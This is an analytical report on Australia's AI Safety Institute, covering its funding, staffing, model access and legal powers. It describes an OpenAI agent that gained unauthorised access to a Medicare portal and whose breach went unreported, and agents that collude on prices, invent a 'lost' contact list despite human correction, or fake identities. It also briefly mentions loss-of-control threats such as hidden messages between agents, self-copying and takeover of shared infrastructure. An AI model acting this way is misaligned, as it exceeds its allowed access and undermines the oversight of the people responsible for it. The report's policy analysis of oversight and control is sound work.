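On 10 August 2026 the Australian AI Safety Institute released what it called its first publication, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report on systems in which AI agents work with or against one another. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) wrote it at the Gradient Institute, and the Department paid for it. O'Callaghan also contributed to the 2025 agent test. This work also predates the Institute. The report follows one that the Department commissioned from Gradient in 2025, which identified six ways in which groups of agents can fail (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Risk analysis techniques for governed LLM-based multiagent systems*, 2025).

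The new report starts from the observation that a group of agents can be unsafe even if each agent is safe. Charlton compared it with traffic, in which every driver can follow the rules and the road can still jam. The Gradient team sorted the risks by how much control the organisations involved have over one another's agents. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' summary of *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) gives an example for each level:

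- One organisation runs every agent. In a public experiment, one agent referred to a contact list that did not exist and asked another to use it. The second created an empty file whose name implied 93 contacts. The rest of the group then put its effort into recovering the "lost" list, although people repeatedly told the agents that it had never existed. Possible controls include fixed formats for messages between agents, a mix of different models, and saved checkpoints that allow staff to undo the damage.
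- Several organisations put agents into a shared environment under agreed rules. Two sellers' agents might each raise a price, observe that the other has matched it, and continue, so that customers pay more although neither seller asked for collusion. Spotting this requires someone who can see all the agents' prices, which means that the companies have to agree to share data.
- Agents meet on the open internet with no common authority. One agent can register several identities that vouch for each other and so earn trust it does not deserve. A possible defence is to limit each person to one basic credential, but the systems for doing that are not widely established.

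For each risk, the paper identifies who could act and where nobody can. This should help regulators separate problems that a company can fix on its own from problems that need shared rules. The paper deliberately makes no policy recommendations.

The report synthesises existing research and industry practice and was not intended to test models. It covers a selection of risks and excludes failures of a single agent. It also cautions that some oversight methods depend on features of current models that may not last. Its conclusions depend on the quality of a literature that it describes as having gaps. Because Gradient conceived and wrote the report, it is better evidence of what the Department is willing to fund than of what the Institute's own staff can do.

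Both sides of the dispute over the Institute's mission can claim AI agents as their subject. The paper linked them to loss of control, in which agents coordinate in hidden messages, copy themselves or take over shared infrastructure. Saeri and Weatherall both gave detailed comments on earlier versions. The Gradient Institute said the subject raised core questions about keeping meaningful human oversight. Yet Solomon (2026), in *When AI agents interact*, presented it on behalf of the National AI Centre to organisations whose agents book appointments, check stock and draft emails. Agents are probably the easiest subject on which the Institute can satisfy both camps, which may be one reason it started there.

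### Alignment research with CSIRO

The second project Charlton announced is about preventing misalignment. CSIRO leads it, with support from the Institute and British partners. The researchers are studying how people can oversee and verify the work of capable systems at scale. This is difficult because a person can check one short answer from a model but not thousands of steps taken by a fast agent, especially when the work is beyond the person's ability. Charlton expected results later in 2026, and none appear to be public yet.

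The Institute also supports alignment research abroad. The UK AI Security Institute lists it among the backers of the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million for such research. Other backers include the Canadian institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. A shared fund is a sensible way for a small institute to support research it could not do alone, though the Institute is backing it alongside companies whose models it is supposed to test.

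Alignment research mainly addresses severe risks, but Charlton linked it to AI systems that might draft legislation, screen welfare claims or manage the power grid. Government agencies already use AI in some of these areas. A reliable way to check such systems would help people with everyday complaints against an agency, if the methods also work on the simpler systems agencies use now.

### What the published work supports

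The published record is strongest on AI agents, testing methods and cooperation with other countries. It contains no Australian test of whether a model helps with weapons, although the Department recruited people to run such tests. It also contains no figures on scams, deepfakes or the other harms the Institute says it monitors.

An institute that finds a model can help make a weapon has good reasons to keep the method, and perhaps the result, confidential, so the Institute may be doing much more frontier testing than the public can see. Publishing a report on AI-assisted scams would carry far less risk, so the lack of one five months after the Institute opened is better evidence that harm monitoring has moved slowly. That evidence is not conclusive, because staff may be briefing regulators privately and five months is a short time for a new agency.

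The Institute could settle much of the dispute without revealing anything dangerous. It could publish how many staff work on each subject, which models it has tested and the purpose of each test, even where it withholds the results. For present harms, the useful evidence would be regular figures, the number of legal gaps that regulators have reported, and what ministers did about those gaps.

The regulator that the government proposed in November 2026 could change the balance between frontier testing and work on present harms, whatever is written on the website. If frontier companies have to allow independent evaluation and the Institute carries it out, that work will come with legal duties and probably deadlines. Piper Alderman's summary of the proposal includes nothing that would create similar pressure to monitor scams or unfair decisions. Conroy would then have to deliberately reserve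 staff time for present harms, since frontier testing would tend to take it.

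## Money, staff and access to models

The government gave the Institute $29.8 million for its first four years, or about $7.5 million a year (amounts are in Australian dollars unless marked otherwise). This budget limits how many specialists Conroy can hire, and it may affect whether AI companies let her staff test new models before release. A larger institute could more easily both test frontier models and address the harms AI already causes.

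### The budget

Ayres would not give a funding figure when he announced the Institute. Treasury published one a month later in its *Mid-Year Economic and Fiscal Outlook 2025–26* (MYEFO), which listed the payments to the Department by financial year (July to June).

| Financial year | Funding for the Institute |
|---|---|
| 2025–26 | $3.6 million |
| 2026–27 | $10.5 million |
| 2027–28 | $7.8 million |
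| 2028–29 | $8.0 million |
| Stated four-year total | $29.8 million |
| Each year from 2029–30 | $7.9 million |

The four yearly figures add up to $29.9 million, not $29.8 million, because Treasury rounds each of them. ABC News (2026) used the higher total for the same decision. iTnews' *Gov backs its own AI adoption with $225m* wrongly reported "just shy of $30 million a year" for four years, which would total nearly $120 million. A table that the Department of Industry, Science and Resources prepared for Senate Estimates, the hearings at which senators question officials about spending, confirms that the $29.8 million covers all four years.

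The first year's money was mostly for setting up the Institute, which opened on 2 June 2026, four weeks before the financial year ended. Half the year had already passed when Treasury published the figures. The figure for 2026–27, Conroy's first full year, is the highest, probably because it includes one-off costs such as computer systems, though Treasury did not break it down. The budget then falls by about a quarter.

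Treasury made the funding permanent, so the Department can offer permanent jobs to the specialists the Institute wants to hire, and the Institute does not have to justify its existence every two or three years. In the same update, CSIRO received $233 million over two years, with later funding left for the government to consider. Husic's expert group on AI was also temporary.

The money also appears to be new. For many other measures, Treasury noted that a department would pay part of the cost from its existing resources, but it made no such note for the Institute. However, in the same update the government took $147.6 million over five years from other industry and science programs, partly by cutting a fund for international science cooperation, and redirected it to "other" priorities in the portfolio. Treasury did not say whether these included the Institute.

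iTnews reported that MYEFO allocated $225.2 million over four years to the government's own use of AI, mostly for GovAI, a secure AI service for public servants. That is more than seven times the Institute's funding, though software for the whole public service would be expected to cost more than a small advisory team. A smaller item, more relevant to the Institute, gave the Digital Transformation Agency, which oversees government technology, $7.7 million over four years to strengthen its AI work and set up a committee to advise on high-risk uses of AI by agencies. Edward Santow had used the Robodebt scheme to argue for that sort of oversight, and the committee means the Institute does not have to provide all of it alone.

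The May 2026 budget does not seem to have changed the Institute's funding. ABC News still reported it as $29.9 million over four years in the last week of that month, although the reporter may have repeated the December figure. The government set that amount almost a year before it proposed the new regulator, which may give the Institute work that the government did not budget for.

### How the budget compares

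Governments announce funding totals that cover different periods, so a fair comparison uses yearly figures. For Australia, the best figure is the permanent $7.9 million a year, because the first year was incomplete and funding in the second was unusually high.

The British institute, which the campaign used as its benchmark, had £66 million a year. At roughly two Australian dollars to the pound, that is about $130 million, or 16 to 17 times the Australian figure. Britain has about two and a half times Australia's population, so its funding per person was six or seven times as high.

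The gap between British and Australian funding is widening. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported in October 2026 that the UK government would put a further £120 million into its institute, and Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) confirmed that the finance minister had included it in his budget. The reports did not state the period the money covers. At the same exchange rate, the increase alone is about eight times Australia's four-year total. The British budget also included £40 million for a unit that will investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents.

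Canada is a closer match. Its government launched an institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, or C$10 million a year. The two countries' dollars have similar values, so Australia spends about three-quarters as much in total. Canada has about one and a half times as many people, so the two spend roughly the same per person. Singapore's institute is harder to compare because it grew out of an existing university research centre that also does other work.

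The Australian budget is therefore ordinary for a country of its size, while Britain's is exceptional. The figures also leave out some support, part of which may cost the Institute nothing. Officials planned for the Department's own staff to help with recruitment, computing, communications and office space, and CSIRO leads the alignment project that the Institute supports.

The institute's budget is ordinary, but it pays for only a small team. If a specialist costs the Department $250,000 a year, including superannuation and overheads, the permanent budget would pay for about 31 people, with nothing left for computing, travel or commissioned research. Britain's institute had more than 100 technical staff in late 2025. The Australian budget reaches $10 million a year only in 2026–27. More than half of the specialists Good Ancestors polled had set that amount as the minimum for working there.

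### The case for $100 million a year

In April 2026, before the federal budget, the independent MP Kate Chaney proposed giving the Institute "no more than $100 million a year", an amount nearly 13 times its permanent funding. Her article in Pearls and Irritations, *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, called this a rounding error in a federal budget of $735 billion. It would be about 0.014% of that budget, which shows that Australia can afford the money but not that the Institute would use it well.

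Chaney wrote that the British institute gets 16 times as much money as Australia's and that "as a result" AI companies give it new models to test before release. She had talked to frontier developers and seen how much they respected the British institute. She expected a better-funded Australian institute to earn similar access, attract leading researchers and influence international standards while governments are still writing them.

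Money helps because good testers are expensive, and developers have little reason to spend time with testers who can't find anything new. But the British institute also had a two-year head start. An Australian team with the same budget would still have to build relationships with developers, who might see little benefit in a second government running similar tests. Chaney is right that reputations in this field form early, which is a good reason to act quickly but also means Australia is already late.

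Chaney also argued that an institute would help business, because companies that test, validate and certify AI tend to settle in countries with strong institutions, and Australia could win some of that work. She cited an estimate that AI could add up to $115 billion a year to the Australian economy by 2030. That figure covers AI as a whole, and she did not estimate how much of it depends on the Institute, or how much the business opportunities she credited to the British institute were worth. Her argument is plausible for companies that test AI, but it is much too weak to justify $100 million a year by itself.

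Her more original point was that, without expert advice, regulators may be too cautious and "inadvertently crush a huge industry". The Business Council and an advocate of strict rules could both agree with that, because a regulator that understands a model can write a narrower rule for it. But uninformed regulators may also fail to act because they do not know that a problem exists, which has been the advocates' usual complaint.

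Spending the money well would be difficult. If half of it went on staff at $250,000 each, the Institute would have to hire 200 people, in a country with far fewer experienced AI safety researchers than Britain or the United States. Chaney's figure was an upper limit, and her reasons support steady growth better than a sudden jump to it. A first step might be to keep the budget at the 2026–27 level of $10.5 million instead of letting it fall, which would cost an extra $2.5 million to $2.7 million a year.

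### What a small institute can do

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told ABC News that the Institute's big challenge was to provide "meaningful support and advice" with the funding it had. He thought it would have to choose its subjects carefully.

Shared testing makes the choice easier. Designing an evaluation is often the expensive part, because specialists have to write the tasks, build the software in which the model acts, and check that the marking is reliable. Once one government has done this, another can run the tests much more cheaply, or check a part the first did not cover, as Australia did with its Mandarin tests in 2025. The agreements with Britain and Canada should give Conroy's staff more methods to reuse.

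A small institute can also study questions that don't require unreleased models. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing AI safety science* lists research on how AI systems behave around other systems, how risks change as they interact with people and organisations, and how tests can detect new risks. Researchers can do much of this work with publicly available models. The Institute's first report, on groups of interacting agents, did not need privileged access to a model.

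But shared testing cannot replace a capable local team. Other countries mostly choose what gets tested, so problems specific to Australia may never come up. Someone in Canberra also has to understand foreign results well enough to tell a regulator whether they matter, which takes much the same skills as producing them.

### Recruitment

The Department advertised the Institute's first jobs in December 2025, and most applications closed on 18 January 2026. It wanted two leaders, a general manager to run the Institute and a Head of AI Safety Research and Testing to design its experiments and lead its research. The other jobs fell into three streams:

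- AI safety research scientists develop evaluation methods and analyse the results.
- AI safety engineers build the testing software, run tests on a large scale and work out why a model failed.
- AI risk specialists follow developments in frontier AI, advise on governance and translate research for policymakers. They need less practical experience with models than the scientists and engineers.

The Department advertised for senior scientists with at least five years of empirical research and senior engineers with at least five years of work with frontier AI systems. Few people anywhere had worked on such systems for five years by January 2026, when ChatGPT was barely three years old, and most of them worked for AI companies that could pay more than a government department. The advertisements described ideal candidates, so the Department may have accepted less experience.

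Every applicant had to be an Australian citizen, and the general manager needed a security clearance. These conditions make sense for a body that works with intelligence agencies and may handle dangerous findings, but the citizenship requirement shrinks an already small pool by excluding foreign researchers who live and work in Australia, including permanent residents. The Department partly made up for this by letting people work from anywhere in the country, which opened the jobs to those unwilling to move to Canberra. It could also keep suitable applicants on a list for up to 18 months and offer them later vacancies.

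The campaign helped find candidates. Australians for AI Safety scheduled two online sessions for applicants, one on 22 December for people in American and Asian time zones and one on 6 January for those in Britain and Europe. The timing suggests that the organisers hoped to bring home Australians working overseas.

The number of people the Department has hired is less clear. Its table for Senate Estimates gives no headcount or vacancies for the Institute. In late May, ABC News described Conroy as the Institute's first confirmed member, but she may already have had colleagues. The officials who monitored risks and dealt with other countries on AI safety were in place before the announcement, and departments rarely name junior staff. The budget suggests a team of a few dozen at most.

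### The timetable

In November 2025, officials at the Department of Industry, Science and Resources told Ayres that recruiting staff and buying computer systems would take several months and would slow down over the summer holidays. They still expected to be able to test frontier models in-house by 30 April 2026. Their work plan's list of risks and dependencies included a lack of interest from applicants, delays in buying technology, and the need for cooperation across the Department.

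| Step | Plan | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Appoint a general manager | Plan recruitment in the week of 24 November 2025 | Conroy started in May 2026 |
| Open the Institute | "Early 2026", according to Ayres | Operational on 2 June 2026 |
| Test frontier models | In-house by 30 April 2026 | Tests with partners began within a month of opening, according to Charlton |

The general manager started after the date by which the Institute was supposed to be testing models. In late May, an official spokesperson still said only that the Institute would be "operational soon". A delay of a month or two is small for a new government body, and officials had warned Ayres about the likely causes.

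Charlton's statement in July does not show that the Institute had caught up, because its partners may have supplied the staff and computers. The officials had promised a capability inside the Department, which is harder to build than one that relies on partners. The government has not said publicly whether the Institute can now run a demanding evaluation by itself.

### Kate Conroy's appointment

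Conroy is a philosopher by training. According to her biography for a conference held by ASPI, the think tank that publishes The Strategist, she has a doctorate from Rutgers University covering the theory of knowledge, cognitive science and applied ethics. Her earlier degree, from the University of Melbourne, specialised in the philosophy and psychology of statistics. This is relevant to the job because many disputes about evaluations concern how much a test result proves.

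She has spent most of her career in government and defence. She was chief scientist of a defence research centre for autonomous systems, where she helped write guidance on the ethical use of AI by armed forces. She then advised the Queensland government on AI safety and contributed to a national framework for AI assurance in government, which Australian governments adopted in 2024.

She also leads the Royal Australian Air Force's work on responsible AI as a reservist. She was involved in introducing the first AI system to run live on one of its aircraft, the P-8A Poseidon. According to ABC News, she described the system as "a helper, not a decider", because it presents data to the crew, who make the decisions. In a 2022 paper, she had warned that armed forces could turn good personnel into "bad apples" by delegating more of their decisions to AI. According to *Philosopher to Head Australian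 Government's AI Safety Institute*, a report on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, she would keep the air force role. The role gives the Institute a useful connection to defence but may take up some of her time.

In *Meet the philosopher tasked with keeping Australians safe from AI*, the journalist Cam Wilson called Conroy "very qualified" but thought the choice "sends a message about what the government wants from this role". The government could have chosen someone from the AI industry or an expert with a stronger technical background. On this reading, ministers wanted an adviser on how institutions should use AI more than a scientist to investigate frontier models. Noetel had hoped for a leader with standing in Silicon Valley, but Conroy's published biography lists no work for a frontier developer.

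The job description supports a more favourable reading. *General Manager, AI Safety Institute*, the advertisement for the post, listed law, economics, public policy and behavioural science as acceptable qualifications alongside computing and mathematics. The role required someone who could deal with ministers, regulators, engineers and intelligence officials. The Department put a second leader in charge of the research program, and an experienced public servant may be better than a scientist at persuading agencies to act on the findings. Conroy has also spent years working on high-risk uses of AI, in aircraft and weapons.

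Conroy's rank may matter more to AI companies than her degree. Her post is in Band 1, the lowest of the Australian public service's three senior executive bands, and the Institute's funding comes under a division head above her. The Department described her job to ABC News as "general manager, AI governance", a title that does not mention the Institute. Developers deciding whether to share an unreleased model will want to know who can sign an agreement and protect their secrets, and a Band 1 general manager will often need someone more senior to do both.

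Which interpretation is right will depend on the quality of the technical leadership. A strong head of research could give the Institute the credibility Noetel wanted, whatever the general manager's background. If the Department left the research post vacant or filled it with a generalist, Wilson's interpretation would be much more plausible.

### Access to models

A government can test a model before release only if the company agrees or the law requires it. Australia has so far depended on agreement. The Institute works with frontier developers under memorandums of understanding, which record what each side intends to do but courts normally cannot enforce. Chaney's *AI Policy Whitepaper* (2025) had named OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic as developers an institute should work with.

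The terms of a memorandum matter more than the number of companies that sign one. Testers who get only a few days with a finished product can do little more than check what the company has already reported. They learn much more if they get the model weeks before release, along with a version that has its safeguards switched off, because they can then also measure abilities that the safeguards would hide. They also need to know whether they can publish their results or share them with an allied government. The government could disclose these terms without revealing technical secrets.

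After a company releases a model, the Institute can test it as any other customer can. That is enough for much of its work, such as studying how agents handle private data, but it does not cover models that a company decides are too dangerous to release.

In April 2026, the British institute was among the first organisations to publish an evaluation of Mythos, a model that Anthropic had held back from the public as too "dangerous", ABC News reported. Chaney wrote that month that Australia "had no such opportunity". She blamed the Australian Institute's funding, but the Institute had not yet opened and its general manager had not started work, so there was hardly anyone to accept an invitation. She conceded that an underfunded institute might not have been able to contribute much anyway. Her statement may not cover Australia's intelligence agencies, which would be unlikely to announce that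 they had seen such a model.

The May agreement with Britain is a partial remedy, because Australia could learn what British testers find out about the next model like Mythos. But in its release, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology did not promise Australia access to the models. British testers probably also owe the companies some confidentiality, which could limit what they share.

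A month later, access became a problem for many more Australians. According to the Australian Academy of Science's *To make AI work for Australia's interests*, published in July 2026, the United States imposed export controls in June that restricted the most advanced AI models to US nationals, and Australian researchers and companies lost access to them. The Academy was arguing for more public spending on Australian science and computing, so it had a reason to stress the episode. It did not name the models or say whether allied governments were exempt, and its account is too early to show how long the controls lasted. Charlton said in July that the Institute was testing frontier models, so it evidently still had access to some.

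A rule based on nationality would exclude all of the Institute's staff except those who are also American, because the Department hires only Australian citizens. More money would not solve this. Chaney's plan assumes that a capable institute can earn a company's trust, but the company cannot share a model with foreign testers if its own government forbids it.

The law that the Australian government proposed in November 2026 would change the basis of access by requiring companies to allow independent evaluation. According to Piper Alderman, it would apply to frontier companies that wish to operate in Australia. The government has not yet settled which models the law would cover. Whether evaluators would see a model before its release matters just as much, because a duty that began only at release would not have given Australia access to Mythos.

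Even a well-drafted law requiring access to models would depend on how much companies value the Australian market. A developer that kept a model out of Australia might not have to give the regulator access, although criminals or foreign governments could still use that model against Australians. If American export controls prohibited the access that Australian law required, a company could not obey both countries' laws. Australia would then have to negotiate with the US government to exempt its testers.

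## Advice or legal powers

Australian law allows AI companies to refuse to let the Institute test their models and to ignore its advice. Within days of the announcement, John Pane of Electronic Frontiers Australia doubted that such a body could protect anyone. Ministers thought existing regulators had the necessary powers and mainly lacked technical knowledge, which the Institute would supply. Less than a year later, the same government proposed a regulator that could penalise frontier AI companies.

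### What the Institute can and cannot compel

A public servant can order a company to do something only if an Act of Parliament gives that power to the official, the minister or the agency. Parliament has passed no such Act for the Institute, so the Institute cannot demand a model or a company's own test records, require a company to report an accident, delay a release or impose a fine. The government could also close the Institute or merge it into another team without asking Parliament. The Business Council's proposal for a statutory body would have made that harder.

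If the Institute's staff find that a new model is unusually good at helping hackers, they can tell the developer, which may fix the problem, and warn security agencies and regulators. One of those regulators, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission, can force companies to hand over documents and take them to court, but only over possible breaches of the competition and consumer laws it enforces. If the developer has not misled anyone about its product, the regulator may have no grounds to act. The warning still gives agencies time to strengthen their defences, but the model stays on sale.

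The Institute's role falls well short of the compliance role that Ayres and Charlton promised in November 2025 and the ACTU welcomed. *Australian Government to establish AI Safety Institute*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, described the new body more cautiously as a "technical and coordination hub" and noted that the government had released no new binding obligations. That description fits what the Institute became. The promised "capability" to ensure compliance could only mean staff who can help a regulator show that a company has broken the law, and ministers could have prevented the confusion by saying so.

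### What the government dropped

Critics mainly object that the government abandoned its plan for binding rules on high-risk AI while it was creating the Institute. Husic's September 2024 proposal contained a definition of high-risk AI, ten guardrails and three options for writing them into law, according to AMTIL's *The Federal Government is introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024), an article from a manufacturing industry body. The Department had set up a temporary group of 12 experts from law, ethics, technology, industry and universities, partly to advise on those options (Parliament of Australia's *Policy and regulatory environment*).

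The ADM+S Centre argued that the guardrails would have imposed basic duties of fairness, accountability and transparency on organisations that supply or use AI in high-impact settings throughout the economy. It criticised the government for dropping them "with almost no explanation" after two and a half years of consultation and expert advice had found existing laws inadequate. This criticism is serious because the National AI Plan made existing laws the foundation of the government's approach. The government's partial answer is that it was reviewing the law one field at a time, but this does little about general-purpose models.

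The Institute was never a replacement for the guardrails, because the law the government withdrew was aimed mostly at a different problem from the one the Institute would help with. Critics who wanted both an institute and an AI Act, as the campaign did, could welcome the Institute and still be angry about the law's withdrawal.

The planned advisory body disappeared at about the same time. Its outside members could have disagreed with a minister in public, whereas the Department decides how much of the Institute's advice to release. The Department could try to withhold that advice as officials' deliberations, as it did with parts of its briefing to Ayres.

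### The case for advising regulators

Ministers replied that advice works faster than legislation. If existing law is as "strong" and "adaptive" as Ayres and Charlton said in their release, a regulator can act on a warning without waiting for Parliament. Charlton added that detailed rules go out of date quickly.

Australia has one good example of this approach in the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, insurers and pension funds. *From Principles to Power Points*, by the law firm Clayton Utz, notes that the authority has moved from a general framework to specific expectations of how boards and senior executives manage AI. It did so without waiting for an AI Act. An institute that told the authority which models leak data, or which automated checks fail, would improve those expectations.

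But the authority can act quickly because it already supervises every bank. No Australian regulator supervises frontier model developers in that way, so the Institute has no one to advise who could give them similar instructions. The argument for advice is therefore convincing for banks and medical devices, but much weaker for the companies the Institute was meant to understand best.

By mid-2026 the government was also looking for gaps in the laws it had called strong. In the Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities*, six ministers set out plans that included examining changes to consumer law and a framework to regulate automated decisions by federal agencies. The consumer work covers purchases that AI agents make for people and prices that shops set by watching individual customers, according to GovTech Review's *Government's AI safety priorities announced*. These are modest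 promises, but by examining changes to consumer law the government has accepted that it may be inadequate.

### Binding standards, July 2026

The government had already turned towards binding rules that month, for reasons that had little to do with frontier models. Its March 2026 expectations for data centres were only guidance. On 15 July, in the Australian Government's *AI in Australia's interests*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised to replace guidance with mandatory Australian Standards for AI. Large data centres would have to underwrite their own new power supply, pay the full cost of connecting to the grid, cut their demand when the grid needed it, and use water efficiently. Albanese also promised that no company should train AI on Australian creative work without the artist's control.

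On the same day he set up an Office of AI in his own department. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI* lists two jobs for it, to coordinate the design and legislation of the standards and to "unlock AI training in Australia". The second job could work against the first, since the same officials will write rules for companies they want to attract.

The July release contained almost nothing about the safety of models. Safety appeared once, after energy and water, among the requirements for data centres and AI training, and ministers mentioned the Institute only as a recent achievement to build on. According to Gadens' *Prime Minister announces national AI regulation*, Albanese said the framework would not try to legislate for every eventuality and would leave room for the technology to change. He wanted it to go to Parliament in early 2027.

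The Centre for Future Work's *Five work-related commitments the PM should include in his mandatory AI standards* contrasted the announcement with the government's position in December 2025, when it still relied on voluntary guidance and existing law. The centre, which researches labour issues, called the change potentially significant if the government backed it with new regulatory tools and the capacity to enforce them, which an advisory institute could not provide.

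### The Medicare portal and the review

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a Medicare statistics portal, and the Australian government did not learn of it until September. The agent did not obtain sensitive personal data, according to a Bloomberg report in Business Standard. Albanese called the direct consequences minor but was angrier about the disclosure. His government commissioned a rapid review by federal agencies, which his department led.

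A parliamentary committee on AI, set up in August with members from both major parties, questioned OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, in October. He repeated the company's apology and said staff could now stop training if a model used the internet in a way it was not supposed to. According to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026), he also said OpenAI would support a mandatory reporting framework. OpenAI had little to lose by supporting a duty to report after having to apologise for its silence, but his answer removed an obvious source of opposition.

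In a letter to Albanese on 12 October, the committee asked the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. It also asked that companies be allowed to train models in Australia only if they gave Australian security agencies early access to new ones. This condition would give the Office of AI's second job a safety purpose, because the government believes that training in Australia would bring it more "access and influence" with frontier companies. It would give Australia no leverage over models trained elsewhere, which include today's most capable ones.

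The review made 18 recommendations, and the government accepted all of them on 10 November. One was to consider requiring reports by a deadline when a model misbehaves or an agent carries out a cyber attack. The reviewers also suggested a criminal offence of "failure to prevent", which would apply when a company's model does harm that the company did not take reasonable steps to stop. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said no one should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". Hacking offences usually depend on what a person intended or knew, which is hard to prove when nobody instructed the agent to break in.

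It remains unclear whether existing criminal law would have been enough. Several Australian experts had called for a prosecution. The Australian Federal Police said it had not received a formal report of a crime, had not begun an investigation, and saw no need for further action at that stage. Because the portal belonged to the government, any such report would presumably have come from a government agency. Information Age reported that Albanese did not answer directly when journalists asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not broken the law. He suggested that the full review was being kept secret for national security reasons, so outsiders cannot check its conclusions about the law.

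The incident is nevertheless the best evidence so far about the limits of an advisory body. The Institute opened in the month of the breach, so nobody could fairly expect it to have prevented the breach. An older, better-funded institute would probably not have prevented it either if the agent was still in training, as Kwon's remedy suggests, because testing a finished model before release would have come too late. The Institute and the regulators it advises could not respond to a breach they had not heard about, and the government could have learned of it in June if the law had required OpenAI to report it.

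### The regulator and the Institute

On the same day as the review's recommendations, the government announced that it intended to legislate for frontier AI companies. A company that wants to operate in Australia would have to keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment, manage serious risks from its models and publish its safety framework. It would also have to allow independent evaluation and quickly notify the government of incidents. A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties". According to Piper Alderman, each duty reflects a recommendation in the parliamentary committee's letter.

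Officials said the regulator would impose the penalties and the Institute would assess the models. Piper Alderman also says the Institute will provide "oversight as global standards evolve", but the phrase does not define a task. If the law follows this plan, companies will have to cooperate with the Institute, which will remain a testing body without the power to punish them.

There is a good reason to separate testing from enforcement. Companies tell testers more when the testers cannot fine them, and staff who spend months arguing about whether a finding will hold up in court have less time to make new ones. But a compulsory evaluation is no longer a friendly exchange. A developer that knows the Institute's results may go to the regulator could send lawyers to meetings instead of engineers, and share only what the law requires.

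"Limited use" protections restrict how authorities can use information from a company's own report against it, so the company has less reason to hide an incident. The review recommended exploring them, and the government accepted the recommendation but did not mention them in its announcement. In its final report in November, the parliamentary committee wanted to extend them to information that companies must report. Regulators could still investigate independently and impose penalties based on what they found, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026).

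The committee also envisaged different evaluators, who would work inside a company with "employee-like access" to its systems and activities. It suggested that companies training models overseas could meet the requirement through the network of national institutes. This is more realistic for Australia than sending its own staff to California, since the Institute can afford only a few dozen people. But Australian ministers would then depend on foreign evaluators for the facts an Australian regulator would act on. The committee recommended more money for the Institute, which would need it under either plan. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked the government to set capability requirements for whoever tests the models.

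British MPs reached a similar conclusion about the institute that Australia had copied. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, listed ten gaps in British protections, including the lack of legal powers to access models. The British institute is widely respected but depends on voluntary cooperation, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The British institute is also far better funded than the Australian one, so Australia could not expect money alone to solve the problem.

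The MPs wanted a regulator separate from the institute, as in the Australian plan, but with stronger powers. It could pause high-risk training, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service whose risks nobody could control. Australia's announcement mentions penalties but no power to stop a release. A fine works if the threat of it deters a company from breaking the rules. It is much less useful when a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, because nobody can recall the copies.

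### The 2025 decision in hindsight

In practice, Australia has built the technical team first and is adding the powers later, which is a sensible order. The proposed regulator needs people who can run and interpret evaluations. If hiring had begun only after the law passed, the regulator would at first have been unable to judge the companies' answers. The government's change of course therefore does not show that setting up the Institute was a mistake.

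In 2025, however, ministers presented the Institute and existing law as the approach itself, with a general promise to intervene if necessary. The events of 2026 count against that position for frontier companies. They support Husic's guardrails much less clearly, because the new proposal is a different kind of law.

| | Guardrails proposed in 2024 | Protections proposed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Organisations that supply or use AI in high-risk settings | Frontier AI companies operating in Australia |
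| Stage covered | Testing before and after release, as Husic described it | All stages of development and deployment |
| Enforcement | Depended on which of three legal options the government chose | A new regulator with penalties |
| Status | Abandoned in 2025 | No bill published |

A recruitment firm that uses unfair software would have had duties under the guardrails but will probably have none under the 2026 proposal. The proposal would require OpenAI to secure an agent still in training and report its escape, which a law about high-risk uses might not have done. The advocates who worried most about catastrophe have got more of what they wanted, while Pane and the ADM+S Centre can fairly say that the government has still not replaced the guardrails it dropped.

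The government could also have imposed a narrow duty to report serious incidents in 2025, without reviving the guardrails or deciding what a frontier model was allowed to do. This would have given the Institute something to work on from its first month. The duty might still have come too late for the Medicare breach, since Parliament would have had to pass it within six months, but Australia would have been much closer to having a reporting duty.

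The government has not decided whether the proposed law will define a frontier company by its computing power, its models' capabilities or its revenue. That choice will determine whether the law covers only a handful of American firms or also the Chinese developers that give their models away. The government has not defined "rapidly" or announced a start date. It has also not said how large the penalties will be, whether directors could be personally liable, or where in government the regulator will sit.

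No legislation has appeared. Ministers expect to publish more detail by the end of 2026 and introduce the standards to Parliament in 2027. On 24 November, Information Age's *AI making foreign interference 'faster, cheaper', Wong warns* still described the regulator as a plan. The parliamentary committee's 46 recommendations do not change the law. Until Parliament acts, the Institute works with frontier companies on the same voluntary terms as when the agent got into the portal.

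## How far the advocates shaped the result

On the day of the announcement, Australians for AI Safety welcomed the Institute and quoted Greg Sadler as saying that it "wouldn't have happened" without the hundreds of people who had signed letters, made submissions and contacted MPs. Ayres and Charlton did not mention the campaign in their release, and they told reporters that they were delivering what Australia had promised at Seoul. Neither account is strong evidence on its own, because campaigners like to tell supporters that their signatures mattered, and ministers would rather be seen keeping a promise than giving in to pressure.

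The Australian Academy of Technological Sciences and Engineering (ATSE) also claimed credit. Its *AI Safety Institute a welcome first step towards seizing our AI opportunity* (2025) quotes its chief executive, Kylie Walker, as "pleased to see the Government take up ATSE's recommendation". ATSE had published that recommendation only the week before, in an investment plan written with the consulting firm Kearney. Ayres's office was already collecting material for the announcement that week, so the plan cannot have prompted the decision unless ministers had seen it much earlier. The campaign has a better claim because it had been asking since 2024, but Sadler and Walker both made the same weak inference, that having asked first meant they had influenced the decision.

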